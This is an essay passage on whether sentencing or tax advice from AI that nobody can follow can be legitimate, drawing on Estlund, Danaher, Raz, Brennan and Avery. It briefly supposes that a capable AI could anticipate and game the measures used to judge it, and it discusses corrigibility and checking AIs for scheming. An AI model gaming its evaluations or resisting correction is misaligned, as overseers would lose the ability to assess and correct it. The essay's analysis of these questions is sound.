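Horizon processed nearly all transactions correctly, but that does not justify the presumption in prosecutions, because prosecutors did not choose transactions at random. Suppose a system covers 10,000 branches and shows a false shortfall at 10 of them. If someone has stolen money at 20 others, the system reports 30 shortfalls. It is then wrong about a third of the people it appears to incriminate, even though it is right about 99.9% of branches.

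An AI adviser's average accuracy can mislead in the same way. An adviser that is right about 99% of benefit claims may be wrong about a much larger share of appealed claims, because claimants are more likely to appeal when something has gone wrong. A tribunal that presumed the advice correct because of the 99% figure would be applying that figure to the cases where it is least informative.

The people who ran Horizon could have found its faults, since Fujitsu kept logs and engineers could read them. With an AI whose reasoning nobody can follow, a claimant might get every record she asked for and still be unable to show where it went wrong. If she had to prove an error before anyone examined the basis for the advice, the advice would be almost impossible to challenge. A fairer rule would require the agency to show that it had tested this version of the AI on cases like hers, and would let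 her lawyer run her case again with the disputed facts changed.

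## Whether a judgment people cannot follow can be legitimate

People may be unable to challenge an AI's advice because they can't find the error, or because there isn't one. Suppose a court's AI adviser recommends 31 months in prison for a man who robbed a shop. The law allows 24 to 60 months, and judges in the state usually give about 48. The recommendation passes every check the court can run: the adviser has an excellent record on past cases, its answer stays the same when a clerk changes the man's name, and rival AIs find no flaw. But its reasoning is too long and subtle for anyone to explain why it chose 31 months. A similar adviser, with equally good test results and reasoning that is just as hard to follow, has proposed a tax reform to the state's legislature. If both recommendations are right, can they bind the people they affect?

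### Being right and having the right to decide

Even if 31 months is the right sentence, and evidence about the adviser gives the court good grounds to believe so, that doesn't settle whether anyone has the right to impose it. A neighbor who correctly concludes, on excellent evidence, that the man deserves 31 months still has no right to lock him up.

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund distinguishes two things a state needs. It has *authority* if its commands can create a moral duty to obey, so a tax law without authority gives nobody a duty to pay. It has *legitimacy* if the process behind its commands makes it morally permissible to issue and enforce them, so a state without legitimacy does wrong when it jails people for not paying.

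Estlund thinks that a mistaken decision can have both legitimacy and authority. After a properly run trial, a jailer may not free a convict he believes to be innocent, even if he is right. Similarly, people must pay a tax that is somewhat higher than is just if the legislature passed it after open debate. But the procedure's overall accuracy still matters. If courts decided guilt by tossing a coin, it is hard to see why a jailer should respect the result. Estlund therefore bases democratic authority on a procedure that does better than chance and is the most accurate of those that people can generally accept. He doesn't think a more accurate procedure would have the same authority if people could not generally accept it.

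### Why knowing best does not make one the boss

Estlund accepts that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know them better than others. He denies that this gives those people a right to rule, and calls the inference the *expert/boss fallacy*: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon knows more than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so an expert who wants to rule them needs some other justification.

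Estlund holds that this justification must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. He excludes the views of people who are vicious or crazy, but includes many that are reasonable and mistaken. Even if the pope had a direct line to God, a state could not use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists. In the online magazine Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund made the same argument against the economist Bryan Caplan, who favored giving economists more political power. Estlund thought the proposal failed because reasonable citizens could doubt that economists know best. Caplan objected that majorities boss people too. In a reply, *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund agreed, and added that a boss can be legitimate, though not simply because he knows best.

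An AI adviser has no formal authority. The judge's power comes from the law, and Estlund's argument doesn't stop her from taking advice. The argument applies if her only reason for choosing 31 months is the AI's superior expertise, because the man must then accept prison on the basis of expertise he may reasonably doubt. Some of these doubts are easier to answer for an AI than for a pope, because its results on thousands of past cases can be published. A skeptic might then accept that the AI predicts reoffending well, but could still reasonably dispute its judgment of how much punishment a robbery deserves.

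### Reasons that citizens can assess

Estlund draws on the American philosopher John Rawls, who argued that political power is legitimate only if citizens can justify it to one another with reasons that all reasonable people could accept. Rawls called this *public reason*, and he allowed citizens to rely on scientific conclusions that aren't controversial. A voter who can't read a clinical trial can accept a vaccination law because thousands of other people can read the trial and would object if it were bad. The voter has no such check on a tax reform if no human can follow the reasoning behind it.

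The legal scholar John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, applies a similar idea to algorithms. *Algocracy* is his term for a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. He separates the worry that such systems collect data secretly from the worry that nobody can understand how they reach their results, and argues from the second:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
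2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits participation and comprehension.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each product wherever there is room on the shelves. Workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the algorithm's directions. He thinks citizens need more than this general understanding. It would not be enough to tell someone facing a tax audit that the system picks likely evaders. If the state is to treat people as moral equals, they must be able to scrutinize the factors that make the system work, though not every detail of it.

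He doubts that having a person review the output would help. Reviewers can't assess a process that nobody can interpret, and if only specialists can interpret it, everyone else has to defer to the specialists. Giving each citizen an AI assistant may not help either. The best human-computer chess teams of the time were not those that understood chess best, because top players could hurt their team by second-guessing the computer too often.

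Even so, Danaher does not want to ban these systems. He judges legitimacy by both procedures and outcomes, and an algorithm may catch more tax evaders or treat minorities more fairly than officials do. In his view, the 31-month sentence loses some legitimacy because nobody can follow the reasoning, but a large enough benefit might outweigh that loss.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) replies that being hard to understand makes a government illegitimate only when it leads officials to violate duties they owe to the public. Algorithms don't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. This may weaken Danaher's case against an algorithm that governs alone, but it helps a judge with an AI adviser less, because she still owes the man a fair hearing and an explanation.

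The law article *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* opens with the claim that people can contest only what they can comprehend, which seems too strong as a general claim. Without following any of an AI adviser's reasoning, a defendant could show that it counted someone else's conviction or that it contradicted itself. But he can't contest the weight it gave to, say, his age if nobody knows what that weight was or why it was given. His lawyer could win an argument about the facts and still be unable to challenge the part of the decision that determined most of his sentence.

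### Rost's six tests

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that these difficulties all arise because theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. Nobody had to state this assumption while all rulers were human. Public reason assumes that citizens can follow a justification, and theories of accountability assume that an overseer can evaluate an answer.

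To examine whether a judgment people cannot follow can be legitimate, Rost imagines a superintelligent AI that can make binding decisions in a limited field, such as whether countries are complying with a treaty. Human institutions can override it and must periodically renew its mandate, and it sincerely tries to do its job. Rost then applies six tests.

| Test | Question | Result for the imagined AI |
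|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can the people it governs assess and accept the justification for its power? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can others see what it does, demand answers and impose penalties? | Compromised, but technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its decisions? | Fails, and needs new theory |
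| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Can government keep working if it breaks down? | Fails, but better institutions might help |

The last two failures are familiar. Having several AIs check one another would reduce the damage if one broke down. Independent reviewers could enforce limits on the AI's field, though there would be constant pressure to loosen them. A legislature that saw the AI succeed with treaties might let it handle trade, and then migration, each time by a proper democratic vote.

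Rost thinks institutional design can't repair the failures of legitimacy and non-domination. To explain the failure of legitimacy, Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, with warnings about its limits, although the company kept its method secret. Publishing the formula would have solved that problem, but publishing all the reasoning behind the 31 months would not help because nobody could understand it.

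According to the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of non-domination, people are unfree if someone *could* interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never does. The usual remedy is to give people effective ways to contest decisions. Rost argues that when the power to interfere comes from a difference in ability, it is unclear what effective contestation would mean.

Safeguards that normally fail separately could also fail together if overseers can't evaluate an AI at all, because they then couldn't judge its explanations, question it usefully or know when to penalize it. By contrast, a central bank that explains itself badly still has to answer to legislators, who can assess inflation for themselves and replace its leaders.

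One might object that tests drawn from democratic theory were bound to fail an AI that no citizen can understand. Rost replies that the tests don't fail everything, since they give varied results for existing institutions. This answers only part of the objection, because those institutions all consist of people or use fairly simple tools. Rost also treats each test as necessary but admits that real institutions don't fully pass all six. Failing one therefore doesn't by itself show that an arrangement is worse than what exists now.

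The assumption Rost identifies may also be narrower than Rost suggests. Most citizens can't follow a central bank's models either, and, as with Hardwig's physicists, they seem to need only somebody who can. This would explain why the 31-month sentence seems different from ordinary expert advice, even though the man could probably follow neither.

Rost's case concerns an AI with binding power, whereas a judge or legislature can refuse an AI's advice. But Rost expects the same problems to arise earlier, with AI advisers. They would arise if officials could refuse the advice but never had a good reason to.

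### Authority as a service

Rost thinks the most promising argument that the decisions could be legitimate comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. On his *service conception*, an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people act on reasons they already have. Citizens have reason to pay a fair share towards schools and hospitals, but few could work out what that share is. If they come closer to paying it by obeying the tax authority than by deciding for themselves, the authority has a claim to their obedience, even if they don't understand its calculations.

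Raz added that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Choosing whom to marry is an obvious example. Setting a tax rate probably isn't one, but a legislature might still think that a political community should decide for itself how much the rich owe the poor, even if an AI would decide better.

When a judge takes advice from an AI, the test applies separately to the AI's authority over the judge and to the court's authority over the man she sentences. The judge has reason to sentence justly, so she should follow the AI if this makes her sentences more just. But the man might accept that the AI is a good guide for judges without accepting that the court may imprison him on the AI's advice.

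### A duty to use better methods

The American philosopher Jason Brennan argued in *Against Democracy* (2016) that it is presumptively unjust to take away people's liberty or property through incompetent decisions. If so, officials who know of a provably better method seem to have a duty to use it, or at least consult it, unless they have a very good reason not to. A judge who ignored the AI and gave the man 48 months would take away 17 months of his freedom. He could fairly complain that she had a better method available and preferred her own judgment.

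Brennan also has an answer to Estlund, which *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* describes as clever. He claims that incompetent people are not entitled to exercise power over others, rather than that experts are entitled to rule. This avoids the expert/boss fallacy, but it doesn't establish that an AI should hold the power instead. Showing that a judge sentences incompetently would be a reason to take sentencing away from her, but the state would still need to explain why it should go to an AI rather than a better judge, a panel or a simple published formula.

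### Handing over most decisions

A more ambitious proposal would let AIs make most high-stakes decisions. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a pseudonymous writer, defends it in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a personal guest post for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. The writer expects future AIs to be wiser, more virtuous and faster than people, and wants them to revise their values as they reflect. People would hand over these decisions only after seeing strong evidence that the AIs weren't scheming, were good at moral philosophy and had reasonably stable values. The AIs would also need a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work, such as running a company.

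One objection to handing power to AIs is that it would disenfranchise people. Bentham's Bulldog replies that most future minds may be digital, so reserving power for humans could exclude far more beings than it protects. Giving those minds the vote would eventually transfer power by ordinary liberal means. People could also keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what happened in the rest of space. Democratic participation may be valuable mainly because of the decisions it produces. Societies already stop children from voting, and adults let elected representatives decide for them.

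The argument about digital minds depends on AIs having experiences and interests that matter morally. Even if some AIs eventually have them, that gives the judge no reason to follow her adviser on a robbery now. The comparison with representatives is more relevant, but voters can usually follow a representative's reasoning well enough to judge it, and can remove one whose reasoning they dislike. Children gain the vote when they grow up, but people might never catch up with the AIs. Estlund disputes the claim that participation matters only for its results. Bentham's Bulldog argues that the stakes are high enough to outweigh the loss of participation either way, without trying to settle that dispute.

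### Who measures the results

Each of these arguments depends on someone measuring performance. Raz's citizens have to know that they do better by obeying, and the duty to use better methods applies only when somebody has shown that a method is better. If nobody can tell whether an AI's decision was the best one, nobody has shown that the AI is better, so the duty doesn't arise. A defender of the duty might reply that nobody can then tell that the decision did harm either, but that doesn't show that the AI is better.

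Bentham's Bulldog suggests testing AIs' philosophical ability with benchmarks and by asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best people. This proposal faces the credentials problem.

The effects of prison sentences are easier to measure than those of tax reforms. A court could take 2,000 robbery cases, show judges the AI's recommendation in a random selection of them, and count how many robbers in each group reoffend within three years of release. If 24% reoffended with the AI's advice and 30% without it, the court would have good evidence that the advice prevents crime, but it would not know whether the robbers in either group got the punishment they deserved.

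A country can't usually try a tax reform on half its economy. If revenue rises by 4% the next year, people will argue about how much it would have risen anyway. Rost adds that a much more capable AI could anticipate which measures people will use to judge it and influence those measures. For example, an adviser that knew the legislature would look at first-year revenue could design a tax that brings later payments forward.

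### Would it be law at all?

Joseph Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, asks whether law made or substantially shaped by AI could have the legitimacy of human law even if the AI matched human legal reasoning perfectly. He calls this the *hard problem*, in contrast to "easy" problems such as bias and secrecy, for which people can at least imagine a solution. Better measurement would not answer his question. People may care who made the law even though most don't care whether a person or a machine performed a successful operation.

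Avery gives two kinds of reasons for thinking so. The first is that law depends on people deliberating together and answering to one another. Someone who contests a fine in a small-claims court expects a person to listen, explain how the arguments affected the result, and take responsibility for it. A printed decision would not provide this, even if it were correct. The second is that judging requires a first-person point of view. A judge can treat a reason as her own, change her mind when someone criticizes it, and deserve blame if she is wrong. On this view an AI only imitates these things, though Avery notes that philosophers disagree about what consciousness is and whether machines could have it.

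Avery also ran experiments in which participants read the same court opinion about permitted uses of a public park. He told them that the court had worked alone, had used AI for research, or had approved an opinion that AI researched and drafted. Participants gave the opinion significantly less moral authority when told that AI had drafted it than when told that the court had worked alone. AI research alone also lowered the ratings, but by less. Similar experiments on legislation had similar results.

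These findings show how people feel about AI's involvement, which matters because courts depend on voluntary obedience, but they don't show that the feeling is correct. If people in 1900 had given an opinion less authority after learning that a woman wrote it, her rulings would still have been law. Avery acknowledges that the studies are few, rely mainly on surveys and have modest samples. Participants could also read and understand the opinion, so the experiments didn't test how they would react to a ruling that nobody can explain.

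Legal positivists, such as Hart, hold that a rule is law if it passes the tests that officials in that legal system accept, such as a majority vote in the legislature. An AI-drafted tax act that won such a vote would be law, and so would a sentence that a judge properly signed. Avery replies that this explains legal validity but not why people should respect the law. That seems right, and it makes the hard problem narrower than its name suggests. The 31-month sentence could be legally valid, and the open question would be whether the man has a moral duty to accept it. *Superintelligence and Law* predicts that AI lawmaking will challenge theories that trace the legitimacy of legal institutions to their human origins, but suggests that people and AIs may come to shape law together.

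### The robbery and the tax reform

Most of these writers did not have such cases in mind, but their arguments point to fairly clear advice.

| Position | The judge with the 31-month recommendation | The legislature with the tax reform |
|---|---|---|
| Estlund | Treat it as evidence and decide through the court's normal procedure | Debate it and vote, without claiming that the AI's expertise settles the matter |
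| Public reason | Reject it unless she can justify 31 months in terms the man could assess | Reject it unless members can defend it to citizens |
| Danaher | Weigh the expected benefit against the loss of understanding | Do the same |
| Rost | Keep the power to refuse, and rely on the AI only where people can assess results | Do the same, and review its role regularly |
| Raz | Follow it if her sentences are measurably more just when she does | Enact it if it brings people closer to paying a fair share |
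| Duty to use better methods | Follow it unless she has an overriding reason not to | Consult the AI, and adopt the reform unless there is an overriding reason not to |
| Bentham's Bulldog | Follow it if the AI has passed the tests, and build up its record | Do the same, and eventually hand over such decisions |
| Avery's hard problem, if real | Deliberate, and impose only a sentence whose reasons she can own | Deliberate, and pass only a law whose reasons members can own |

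Because 31 months is within the legal range, the judge could easily write an ordinary justification that mentions the man's age and his guilty plea. But those would not be the actual reasons for the sentence, so if he appealed, he would be challenging reasons that did not determine it.

The legislature is in a better position. People can read the new tax rates and work out what they owe, even if nobody can explain why these rates are best. Members can state what the reform is for, publish the results they expect, and have it expire after five years unless they renew it. Voters who dislike the results can vote the members out. Danaher would say that this gives citizens only a general understanding, but demanding more seems too strict for a tax that they can watch and reverse. The demand is more convincing for a prison sentence, because nobody can give a prisoner back the months he has served.

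The direction of the advice matters too. If the judge had settled on 48 months before she opened the AI's memo and then reduced the sentence to 31, none of the man's punishment would depend on the AI's advice. The shopkeeper might reasonably want an explanation, but he isn't going to prison. If the AI had recommended 58 months, with equally good test results, and she had followed it, the man would spend ten extra months in prison for reasons no one could give him. Criminal courts already accept that some guilty people will go free to protect the innocent, and a judge could apply the same caution by letting advice she can't explain shorten a sentence but never lengthen one.
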